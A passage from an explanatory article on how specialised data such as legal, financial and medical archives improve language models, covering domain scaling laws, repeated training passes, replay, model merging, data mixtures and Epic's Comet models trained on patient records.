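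They also held out some of the runs and predicted their loss from the others. R² averaged 0.97 for unseen mixtures, 0.95 for unseen model sizes and 0.91 for unseen amounts of data. The last figure is the lowest of the three, and it matters most to someone deciding whether to gather more data. Model size and mixture strongly affect the loss, so a formula that captures their effects can have a high R² and still misjudge the small gain from the next billion tokens.

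In one practical test, Que and colleagues fitted the law to runs with fewer than 2 billion tokens of music data and used it to predict the loss with 5 billion. The prediction, 0.733, was very close to the measured loss of 0.731.

In a test on legal text, with a fixed computing budget and a mixture that was half legal, the scaling law predicted that the best model would have about 15.5 billion parameters and train on only 0.54 billion tokens. The nearest available model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a loss of 1.31 after 0.59 billion tokens. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on 28 times as much text with the same compute, but its loss fell only to 1.49. The larger model had a head start from its original pretraining, but anyone who adapts an existing model can have that too. On this evidence, starting with a better general model helps more than adding a great deal of domain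 text.

### Estimating the law for a new field

The experiments behind the D-CPT Law took about 150,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, which few hospitals or law firms would pay for. Que and colleagues therefore made a cross-domain version that needs only a short trial run in the new field. It adds one term to the formula, F/K^μ, where K stands for how learnable the field is:

K = w₁/k₁ + w₂·k₂

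Here k₁ is the loss on the field after 1,000 training steps, and k₂ is how far the loss falls over the first 5,000 steps, or about 0.66 billion tokens. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from fields the researchers have already studied. The trial uses about 1% as much compute as a full set of experiments.

They tested this version by fitting it on four of the six fields and predicting the other two, for all 15 possible splits. R² on domain text averaged 0.86, but only 0.59 when they calculated K from the starting loss alone, so including the early rate of improvement made the predictions much more accurate.

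In the cross-domain law, K only adds a constant to the loss. Two fields can start and level off at different losses, but the formula gives both the same benefit from each extra token. A bank could use it to make a rough forecast of its final loss, but not to find out whether banking data bring the unusually high returns it hopes for.

It is also uncertain how far any of these laws extend to large models. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports an R² close to 1 for a law fitted on models below 2.7 billion parameters and tested at 2.7 billion. Thomson Reuters based its model on Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 150 times that size.

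### Company filings and the shallow curve

In a smaller and simpler experiment in finance, *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (Ponnock, 2025) continued the pretraining of two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens of company filings. These were publicly available annual reports, quarterly reports and proxy statements that 1,000 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over ten years. Each model made one pass through the corpus, which took under ten hours on one chip.

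Ponnock compared the loss on other filings after 50, 100, 200 and 400 million tokens. The loss fell throughout for both models, mostly over the first 200 million tokens. Loss on Wikipedia text changed by about 0.01, so the models showed no sign of forgetting. A power law fitted the filings results closely. Ponnock describes its exponents as "shallow", meaning far below 1, but doesn't give their values in the text.

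If the loss follows a/D^b with a shallow exponent such as b = 0.02, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by 1.4%, and the three doublings from 50 to 400 million tokens cut it by about 4%. Ponnock sees the shallow slope as good news, on the grounds that filings are repetitive and follow fixed conventions, so a model learns the essentials from a modest amount of text. But the same slope could mean that there is a lot left to learn and that a model learns it very slowly from more filings.

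The exponents don't show which reading is right. Finding out would require estimating the floor, the loss that no amount of data could get below, and seeing how close the models had come to it. Three doublings are too few for that. The flattening that Ponnock saw after about 250 million tokens also doesn't show that the models had nearly finished learning. Every power law seems to flatten on a graph with linear axes, because each doubling takes twice as many tokens as the last.

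How the models were trained may account for some of the slope. Ponnock used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixth of the rate Que and colleagues used. The Llama models' original pretraining data probably also included many filings or similar text.

Under both readings, a company with 400 million tokens would gain little from a larger archive, because models learn filings quickly and the company already has most of the benefit, or because returns diminish early. Ponnock projects that models of 32 to 70 billion parameters would need several billion tokens to improve by a similar proportion, but this is based on a trend between two small models. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of text, such as a bank's internal credit memos, which the models have not seen and which may not follow set formulas.

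### What each doubling is worth

Neither Que and colleagues nor Ponnock print the constants needed to work out the gain from each doubling. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, give enough for an approximate calculation. They trained models from scratch on small samples of web text and, for each sample, looked for the lowest loss that standard methods could reach, whatever the computing cost. With 200 million tokens the best loss was 3.75. Across their methods, the fitted exponents for data lay between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. Taking 0.235 and 1.92, from near the middle of those ranges, gives

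L = 1.92 + 1.83 × (200 million / D)^0.235

| Tokens of text | Loss | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per 100 million added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.75 | | |
| 400 million | 3.47 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 800 million | 3.24 | 0.23 | 0.058 |
| 1.6 billion | 3.04 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 3.2 billion | 2.87 | 0.17 | 0.011 |
| 6.4 billion | 2.73 | 0.14 | 0.0045 |

Each doubling of the data brings about 85% of the gain from the one before, but the gain per token falls by more than half each time. A batch of 100 million tokens therefore adds about 97% less in the fifth doubling than in the first.

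The experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The table uses web text as a proxy for a field absent from the model's training data. A general model's training data already include a good deal of law and medicine, so for those fields it would start further down the table, where the gains are smaller.

Archives are also hard to double. At its recent pace of growth, Cosmos, the pool of American patient records, doubles in about three years, which is fast for an archive. A legal publisher with 175 years of material cannot double its archive that quickly.

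### Training on the same data again

A holder that can't get more data can train on the same data several times. Most later work on this starts from the measurements in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. For a given amount of computing, up to four passes gave nearly the same loss as new text, and by about the fortieth pass, further passes gave no benefit.

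To describe this, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the D of the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant. While R is small, each repeat is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ levels off at U·(1 + R*), so even endlessly repeated data are worth no more than that many new tokens.

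In this formula the loss levels off, but in practice it often rises because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this but left most of those runs out of their fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) lists the Chinchilla formula's inability to represent overfitting as one of its flaws, and proposes a replacement in which the best choice shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes as data become more expensive. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Chinchilla formula and adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and model size, and shrinks with the amount of distinct text.

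Kim and colleagues showed that much of the overfitting comes from poor settings. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually raised the loss. They then increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero to discourage memorising, to as much as 30 times the usual level. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

Kim and colleagues improved results further by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions (ensembling). Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, trained on 200 million tokens, did as well as standard methods would with 3.75 times the data, a gain of nearly two rows in the table above. They extrapolate that the advantage would rise to 5.17 times with unlimited computing. An ensemble takes a lot of computing to run, but they trained a single small model on the output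 of an eight-model ensemble and kept 83% of the improvement.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier advice on repetition may recommend the wrong balance, because much of it came from experiments that used the same training settings at every scale.

#### How many passes?

The four-pass rule turns out to depend on the size of the model and the amount of training. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on new text. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of new text. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as new ones, and found that it was about

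2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The half-value point is five or six passes at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300. The largest Cosmos model made about eleven passes at 1,700 tokens per parameter. The formula would put that model's half-value point at 16 passes, but Chai and Xiong fitted it to web text and to no more than 300 tokens per parameter.

Larger models benefit from fewer passes over an archive of fixed size. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. An archive therefore also limits how large a model is worth training on it alone. For 500 million tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and just over five passes. More computing beyond that point increased the predicted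 loss.

That limit is severe, but few holders would train a model on their archive alone. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 runs that mixed a scarce dataset, such as German text, mathematics or scientific papers, with plentiful general text. The best number of passes over the scarce data reached 15 to 20, because the steady supply of new text limited overfitting. Larger models began to overfit sooner but reached a lower loss before then.

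Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) also mixed domain data with web text in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, but found that far fewer passes were best. The best number was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and for medical text. Fields with a lower loss could be repeated more, with a correlation of −0.94, though four fields are a weak basis for predicting a fifth. With the total amount of domain training held constant, new text worked better than repeated text in every field. Four passes did little harm for mathematics, while results for Wikipedia text got much worse after two.

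Scarcity may explain some of the gap between the two studies. In one typical case, Sedova and colleagues had 50 million tokens of German for a training run of about 54 billion, or 0.1%. Li and colleagues never used a share below 2.5%. In another of Sedova and colleagues' experiments, the best count dropped from about 30 to under 7 as the scarce datasets grew 25-fold. The Thomson Reuters documents would make up roughly 0.4% of a pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens, which is between the 0.1% and 2.5% in the two studies.

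Fine-tuning, where datasets are tiny, behaves differently again. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of training steps, many passes over a few worked examples of reasoning can beat one pass over a larger set. With 200 examples, repetition also caused less forgetting. This is encouraging for data holders who pay experts to write such examples.

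### Comparing sources by what they cost

Repeating existing data costs little, but a developer may also have money for new data and several sources to choose from. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing among sources, developed at the software company ServiceNow. Its example is a drug company that could filter published papers, generate synthetic chemistry text or buy an expensive database, and must choose before it has any of this data.

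They began with a general model of 7 billion parameters, already trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. It was in annealing, the last part of pretraining, when developers gradually reduce the learning rate to zero. For most sources, they ran six trials of increasing length, from 2 billion to 75 billion tokens. In each trial, 10% of the text came from the source and 90% from the usual mixture. They scored the model on questions from the field and compared it with a model trained for equally long on the usual mixture alone. The difference in score is the source's utility at that trial length. They then used a curve through the trials to predict the utility for any budget, which covers either the cost of preparing the data or the cost of both preparation and training.

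Laboratories often judge a data source from one short trial, but the medical results show that such a trial can mislead. Ostapenko and colleagues compared medical pages that a classifier had picked from a web corpus with a language model's rephrasings of the best of those pages. The rephrased text did better on small budgets, but its returns diminished as budgets grew, and the filtered pages overtook it. The researchers suspect that the rephrased text was too uniform, and their measurements of its vocabulary support this.

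The mathematics experiments, in a field where the model was much weaker to begin with, compared two synthetic datasets. One consisted of school-level problems with solutions written as computer programs. The other was made by removing solutions that did not run and rewriting the problems as dialogues. The plain problems tended to do better on small budgets and the dialogues on large ones, though the difference was smaller than in medicine. Synthetic data can therefore keep improving a model if they are varied enough.

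They ran each trial of a source only once, so small differences between the curves may be noise. They chose the 10% share by trying different shares of the filtered medical pages, then kept it for every source, though another share might have suited some sources better. None of the sources was private. The method would work for a private archive if the buyer replaced the computing cost with the licence fee, but even the shortest trial used 210 million tokens from the source. That is half of Ponnock's corpus, and an owner might hesitate to hand over so much before a sale.

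### Lower loss and better answers

Professionals pay for correct answers, but loss measures correctness only indirectly. Loss is averaged over all tokens, and most tokens in a legal opinion or a company filing are routine. Suppose that one token in 500 determines whether an answer is right, and that training raises the model's probability for that token from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.0044. If training instead makes every token 1% more probable, the loss falls by 0.01, more than twice as much, but the answers may be no better. Some of the improvement on company filings could well come from small gains like these on routine tokens. Ponnock tested no financial tasks and lists such tests as future work.

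Lower loss tends to come with better results. Kim and colleagues chose their best methods by loss alone before running three benchmarks of science and common-sense questions. Models with lower loss made fewer errors on average, and the best ensemble outscored the best standard model by about 9%.

They also tested domain data directly by continuing to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web text. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3% to 30.6% after 4 billion tokens and, in a separate run, to 39.2% after 73 billion. The larger dataset is just over four doublings of the smaller one, so the score rose by an average of about two percentage points per doubling.

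Better training on the same 4 billion tokens produced most of the gain that came from using 73 billion. Several passes over the data and better settings brought a single model to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight reached 40.6%, slightly above the result with 73 billion tokens. The comparison favours the small dataset, since the run on 73 billion tokens used the older settings and would probably have improved with better ones.

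A higher test score can also mislead, because it may reflect practice with the question format rather than knowledge of the field. Ostapenko and colleagues tested their model on the same medical questions in two ways. They had it choose a lettered option, as in an exam, and they compared the probabilities it gave to each answer written out in full. When they removed exam-style questions from the rephrased medical text used for training, the model's exam score fell below that of the model with no added medical text, while its score on written-out answers hardly changed. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, with exam-style questions added about them, raised the medical exam score considerably but left the written-out score unchanged.

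## When in training should scarce specialised data be used?

An institution with a few hundred million tokens of specialised text has three options. One is to mix that text into the web data from the start of pretraining, as a small share of the total, and repeat it many times over a run of hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The developer usually then fine-tunes the model on the same specialised text.

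Continued pretraining begins with a finished model. The institution downloads the weights, raises the learning rate again and trains on a mixture of its own text and general text, often for billions of tokens, before any further post-training.

Fine-tuning alone is the shortest method. The institution trains the downloaded model on its archive for a few passes and stops when the loss on held-out text starts to rise. Many institutions choose this because it looks cheapest. DatologyAI, the data-curation company that worked on Thomson Reuters' archive, calls that reasoning the "finetuner's fallacy".

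### DatologyAI's experiment

DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens, nearly all from Dolma, a public collection made up mostly of web text. It mixed in one of three public datasets of about 300 million tokens each: music written in a text notation, chemistry, or mathematical proofs. The domain data made up 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training tokens, and a control model was trained without any. DatologyAI then fine-tuned every model on the domain dataset at several learning rates and kept the lowest held-out loss.

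The share of domain data in the training mix determines how often the model trains on each text. At 5%, the model trains on 10 billion domain tokens, which is about 33 passes over a 300-million-token dataset, compared with about seven passes at 1%.

| Dataset | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
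| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

A saving of 1.75 times means that the model given music data early needed about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match the control model trained on 200 billion. For the last column, DatologyAI also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same web text and fine-tuned it in the same way. The small model given specialised data early beat this larger one on proofs and came close on music.

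The 133% is less impressive than it looks, because tripling the size of the model hardly helped with proofs, so the gap was small and easy to close. If early data cut the loss on proofs by 1.5% and that was 133% of the gap, the gap was only about 1.1%. By the same arithmetic, it was about 2.5% for music and 3.5% for chemistry.

Models with 2% domain data also scored higher on multiple-choice tests, by up to six percentage points in mathematics and up to four in music theory, but not at every length of pretraining.

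DatologyAI attributes the benefit of early exposure to reduced overfitting. In fine-tuning, every batch consists of domain text, and the held-out loss began to rise after roughly five passes. In pretraining, domain passages are mixed with general text, which makes them harder to memorise. The model that had already seen the music data 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than the control, which was seeing it for the first time.

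Adding specialised data early helped most when the field was very different from the rest of the training text. In a separate test on English-to-Japanese translation, the researchers varied the share of ordinary Japanese in the pretraining data. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the gain from adding translated sentence pairs early rose from about 2% to 5%. Early mixing would therefore probably help less with court opinions, which general models already handle well, than with a bank's internal records or an unusual notation.

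### Predicting when early data start to hurt

Early mixing can also fail. With subsets of 3 million or 30 million music tokens, the benefit shrank or turned negative once pretraining reached 120 billion tokens, because the model had repeated the data too often. The 30-million set worked better when the model trained on general text for 180 billion tokens and then on a mix with 1% music for the last 20 billion. The model still overfitted to the 3-million set with this schedule, because 1% of 20 billion tokens is 67 passes over that set.

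DatologyAI fitted a law to predict this, which the Chinchilla formula cannot do. The new law splits the loss on held-out domain text into the loss on the domain text used for training, which keeps falling, and the gap between the two, which keeps growing. For a fixed domain share it has the form

L(T) = C + A/T^a + G·T^g

where T is the number of pretraining tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms are the training loss and the last is the gap. The loss is lowest where the two changing terms balance, at

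T* = (a·A / (g·G))^(1/(a + g))

Beyond this point, more pretraining makes the model worse at the field. A larger domain share makes the gap grow faster, so the turning point comes earlier. The exponent g stayed below 1 for shares up to 10%, which means overfitting built up slowly enough for dozens of passes to be useful.

The researchers tested the law on music. They used runs with shares of up to 5% to predict, correctly, that a 10% run would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes over the music data. They also added a power law for the improvement from fine-tuning, and correctly predicted that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at about 280 billion tokens. At that point the 5% model had made about 47 passes over the music data. The best share therefore depends on the length of the run: 10% was best for runs under 30 billion tokens, and 2% was best for the longest runs.

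### Is fine-tuning really a fallacy?

DatologyAI makes an economic argument for using domain data early, which is that a smaller model costs less to run. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model with early domain data costs more than fine-tuning an existing model three times as large, but DatologyAI estimates that the savings from running the smaller model make up the difference after it generates about a trillion tokens. A firm with 10,000 employees would reach that total in a year if each employee used 400,000 tokens every working day. That is a lot for people asking questions, but less so for software agents that read long files.

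DatologyAI trained both of its models on 200 billion tokens, while developers of open models use many trillions. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, 75 times as many. A hospital can fine-tune such a model without paying for that training, and DatologyAI did not test whether a small model with early domain data would outperform the fine-tuned one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer who is going to pretrain a model anyway should include the domain data, but much weaker evidence that an institution should start pretraining.

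DatologyAI would also get more work if its customers pretrained their own models. All the domain datasets were public, so the results support only the field claim.

### Forgetting and replay

An institution that starts from a finished model has to deal with forgetting. The model uses the same parameters for every task, so updates that improve its predictions of contracts can damage its arithmetic. In large models the damage is usually gradual. Chen and colleagues, who built Thomson Reuters' model, describe a slow loss of particular abilities that is hard to detect. They monitored it by repeatedly testing the model on small samples of established benchmarks during training.

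The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing general text into the specialised training data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay also made models better at the new field, even though general text took up part of each batch.

They trained models of 150 million parameters on up to 4 billion tokens of web text and only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples. They measured each method by its data efficiency, where a value of 2 means the baseline would need twice as much domain data to reach the same loss.

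| Field | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay and earlier domain data in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Instruction following | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The first column compares fine-tuning with and without replay. The other two use a stronger baseline, where the domain data come at the end of a single continuous run. In the last column, the researchers could also move some of the domain data earlier in that run. Moving data earlier helped in two of the three fields, which gives DatologyAI's advice some independent support. It also made replay less important. When the model had seen three-quarters of the code data earlier, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

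Replay also helped a larger model. When Kotha and Liang used it in fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the model's success at navigating websites rose by up to 4.5% and its accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. They did not have Llama's original training data, so they replayed similar public text, as most institutions would have to.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that as the share of pretraining data in fine-tuning rises, the loss on the new field first falls and then rises, most clearly for small models. Fields that differ greatly from the pretraining data cause the most forgetting and benefit most from mixing in pretraining data.

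But replay does not fully replace early exposure. DatologyAI fine-tuned its music models with 0%, 10% and 20% general text, and the models that had seen music during pretraining did better at every level. A control model without that early exposure still did much worse with 10% replay than an early-exposure model did with none.

The quality of the replayed text matters too. In trials for Thomson, replacing a public replay mixture with one that DatologyAI curated raised scores by an average of 5.4 percentage points on three coding tests and by 7.2 points on questions about medical abstracts. Some of the apparent gain from a specialised archive could therefore come from better general data used alongside it.

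### The learning rate

The largest effect that Kotha and Liang found came from moving the domain data from a separate fine-tuning stage to the end of the pretraining run, and had little to do with replay. The move improved data efficiency by 2.8 times for instruction following, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code.

Kotha and Liang think the learning rate is the likely reason. The loss falls unusually fast as the learning rate is lowered at the end of pretraining (the cooldown, or annealing), so domain data placed there benefit from the drop. Anyone who fine-tunes a finished model has to raise the learning rate again, usually without the optimiser state (the running averages used to set the size of each update). They therefore urge developers to release checkpoints from before the cooldown, together with the optimiser state.

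The cooldown is also a risky time to repeat data. Li and colleagues found that models overfitted after fewer passes when the learning rate began to fall earlier in training, and tolerated the most passes when it stayed constant. The researchers suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low. Someone with a very small dataset may therefore do best to spread the repeats over the whole run and save only a few passes for the end.

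### Strong training, cautious merging

Forgetting was a difficult problem for Thomson Reuters because the company started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that had already been through post-training. Continued pretraining can disproportionately damage what a model learned in that stage. About a third of the 200 billion tokens were replay, but replay alone was not enough to prevent forgetting.

Chen and colleagues first tried gentler training, using lower learning rates, shorter runs, and low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the weights can change. These methods reduced forgetting, but they reduced how much the model learned about its new field by a similar amount. After post-training, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining, either in the professional domains or on general tasks.

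The solution was model merging. The developers average each weight in the trained model with the same weight in the model from before continued pretraining:

merged = λ · trained + (1 − λ) · original

At λ = 1 the result is the trained model, and at λ = 0.1 it is mostly the original.

To find the best combination, they varied the learning rate (four values from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵), the token budget (20, 40, 100 or 200 billion) and λ (from 0.1 to 1). They gave each merged model the same amount of post-training before scoring it. They defined a run's strength as its learning rate multiplied by its token budget, so the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest.

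Strong training followed by a merge that kept less of the trained weights beat the gentler alternatives on both domain and general scores. The learning rate with the lowest training loss also gave the best model after merging, so a developer can choose it by training loss alone and deal with forgetting when merging.

Chen and colleagues found this surprising and do not explain it in detail. One possibility is that a weak run stops before the model has learned the harder material, while a strong run learns it and the merge then reverses much of the damage to the model's other abilities. They plot the scores on a standardised scale, so the sweep ranks the settings but does not show how many points they gained on each benchmark. It also cannot separate the effect of the company's private documents from that of the synthetic and replay data, because every run used the same mixture. The finished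 model still lost some coding ability.

Even so, this experiment is the most relevant one for the owner of an archive, since it used private data and a large finished model. DatologyAI, which recommends adding data early, co-wrote that part of the report on Thomson and so helped to show that adding them late can also work.

### How to divide a training budget

Developers have to decide what share of the training text each field should get, and trying out many mixtures on a large model is too expensive. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted a law that predicts the loss on a chosen field from the mixture:

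L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h₁ to h_k are the shares of the k data sources, and the remaining letters have the same roles as in the Chinchilla formula or are fitted constants. The mixture appears only in its own term, so the best shares are the same for every model size and token budget. In a second version, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best shares can change with scale. Both versions accurately predicted the loss of large models when fitted to 10 to 20 small runs.

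Shukor and colleagues fitted the first version on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model. That model scored 37% on a broad multiple-choice exam, while one trained on the dataset's usual mixture scored 25%, the same as guessing.

The law assumes that every source has an endless supply of new text, which is the opposite of a small archive's situation. Sedova and colleagues dropped this assumption. For a model of fixed size, their law is

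L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh, with D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·D_T

where D is the total number of training tokens and h is the share that comes from the scarce source. D_T is the amount of scarce data after a discount for repeats, and τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one. As h rises, the model repeats the archive more often but sees less new general text.

Ignoring repetition wastes more training tokens than accounting for it. Sedova and colleagues estimated the waste from following each law instead of using the best mixture, and the median was 26% for their own law and 88% for one that counts repeated tokens as new. Their version for different model sizes was less reliable, with a weighted R² of 0.65 to 0.73 when they used it to predict results for a larger model.

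They also found that a developer can filter a scarce source too strictly. After 30 billion training tokens, a model that used roughly the best tenth of a web corpus reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for a model that repeated only the best hundredth. An archive owner may get better results by keeping some less polished documents than by repeating a small selection.

The number of repetitions that works best in a small trial can also be wrong for a larger model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens of medical papers or US case law, which made up 80% of the training text. Of the repetition counts they tried, 8 passes worked best for medicine and 12 for law in a model with 520 million parameters. Using the count that worked best for a model with 80 million parameters would have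 raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 for medicine and 2.49 for law, which are very large increases by the standards of scaling laws.

Li and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models doing best with slightly more passes, but they increased training tokens in proportion to model size, whereas Wang and Kanamori's larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. A pilot run is therefore a safer guide if it has the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the final run. If that is impossible, Wang and Kanamori suggest following the trend across several small models and testing the three most promising numbers of passes at full size. Their shortlist included the best number both times at 520 million parameters, and would have needed about 66% less compute than testing all seven options.

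#### One model or several specialists?

A developer that serves many fields can also train one model for a while, copy it, and train each copy on a different field. *Optimal Splitting* presents a law for when to make the copies. To use its full title, *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* predicts the loss in field k as

L = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D_k^α₁ + c·D^α₂) + B/N^κ

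D is the number of tokens in the shared stage, and D_k is the number in the specialist stage. The constants c and α₂ set how much shared training helps the field, and E_Δ is an extra penalty that shrinks as the model specialises or grows.

With 16 fields, a token of shared training benefits all 16 models, while a token of specialist training benefits only one. Splitting is therefore worthwhile once a specialist token lowers the loss in its field more than 16 times as much as a shared token does. About a sixteenth of the shared text comes from each field, so this happens roughly when text from the other fields starts to hinder learning in that field.

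For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total budget of 720 billion tokens, the law predicted that the best split was 340 billion shared tokens, leaving about 24 billion for each of the 16 specialists. On five kinds of specialised text, the specialists' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was on average 9% lower than that of a single model trained on the whole budget, a drop in loss of about 0.1. The improvement was largest on legal opinions and scientific papers.

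This is consistent with the advice to add domain data early, because the 16 fields were parts of the same web corpus and the shared stage already contained text from all of them. Each field also had plenty of text, whereas a private archive of 300 million tokens would have to be repeated 80 times, or mixed with a great deal of replay, to fill a specialist stage of 24 billion tokens.

### Who can add data early?

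Only an organisation that runs its own pretraining can mix in specialised data from the start. Many organisations could afford to pretrain a small model. Each of DatologyAI's 1-billion-parameter models took about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Thomson Reuters' continued pretraining took about 17 times as many, even counting only the 17 billion parameters that its model uses for each token. Pretraining that model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 75 times as many operations as the continued pretraining did.

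General laboratories can pay for this, but they do not have the archives. A holder that wants its data in a leading model from the start must give the data to one of these laboratories and lose its own advantage. Training on the data dozens of times would also increase the risk of memorisation, in a model that many outsiders can use.

There are some intermediate options. Amazon's Nova Forge offers partly trained models, which avoid some of the disadvantages of starting after the cooldown. Some open research models come with versions saved throughout pretraining, and Chen and colleagues used twelve of these from OLMo 2 to choose their benchmarks. However, these research models are weaker than the best open models, which developers usually release only in finished form. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* also raises the possibility of using only shareable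 data in the joint stage and keeping private data for the specialist stage. Several hospitals could then share the cost of a base model without pooling their records.

For everyone else, who must start from a finished model, the evidence favours continued pretraining with replay, at a learning rate high enough for the model to learn the field, followed by a cautious merge. If the budget covers only fine-tuning, replay is still worth including. It adds training steps, since a run with half general text takes twice as long to get through the same domain data, but fine-tuning runs are usually short enough that this doesn't matter.

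## What have models trained on patient records shown?

Patient records offer the clearest test so far of scaling on institutional data, because several groups have trained models on records alone and measured how they improve with model size and amount of data. These models take lists of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and predict which events come next. They start from random weights instead of an already trained language model, so they have no earlier abilities to lose, but they also can't hold a conversation.

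The largest study is of Comet, the family of models that Epic trained on Cosmos, its pool of American patient records. Epic now calls the work Curiosity. According to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026), researchers in the Cosmos community could use the models starting in February 2026.

### From a medical history to a probability

Hospitals already store most events as standard codes, and each research group turns those codes into tokens in its own way. Waxler and colleagues gave Comet a vocabulary of 7,105 tokens and split long codes into parts, so that related diseases or drugs share a token. An invented visit by a patient with diabetes would look like this:

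| Event | Tokens |
|---|---|
| An office visit begins in family medicine | visit type; department |
| Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes with nerve damage (code E11.42) | E11; 42 |
| Blood sugar test, result in the highest tenth | name of test; tenth band |
| Prescription: metformin (code A10BA02) | A10; BA; 02 |
| The visit ends | end of visit |
| Five months pass | 3–6 months |

Each test result falls into one of ten bands that hold equal numbers of results, so Comet can't distinguish two results in the same band. It reads up to 8,192 tokens of a patient's history. The records don't include doctors' notes, images or vital signs such as blood pressure.

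Training works as it does for text, with the model learning to predict the next token. The probability of a whole sequence of events is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A doctor may want to know a patient's probability of having a stroke within three years. Too many possible sequences of events include a stroke to add up their probabilities directly, so the researchers estimate the total by simulation. Starting from the patient's real history, the model draws the next event at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats until three simulated years have passed. It then starts again from the real history. If 12 of 80 simulated futures include a stroke, the estimated risk is 15%.

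With this method, one model can predict any outcome that has a code, without further training. But its estimates are noisy, especially for rare diseases. Waxler and colleagues ran 60 simulations per patient to predict first diagnoses of six conditions, each of which affected fewer than 1.5% of patients. With 60 simulations, the lowest possible estimate above zero is 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Accuracy rose with the number of simulations and began to level off at about 64, though the number mattered most for predictions of rare diseases.

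### How Comet scaled

Waxler and colleagues kept adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years. This left 118 million patients with 115 billion events, or 151 billion tokens. They set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing.

To choose the sizes of the final models, they first trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, on four fixed computing budgets. At each budget the loss formed a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models could not learn enough and the largest used up the budget before they had read enough tokens. The lowest point of each curve gives the best number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, for a computing budget C. Across budgets, these followed power laws:

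N ∝ C^0.520 and D ∝ C^0.512

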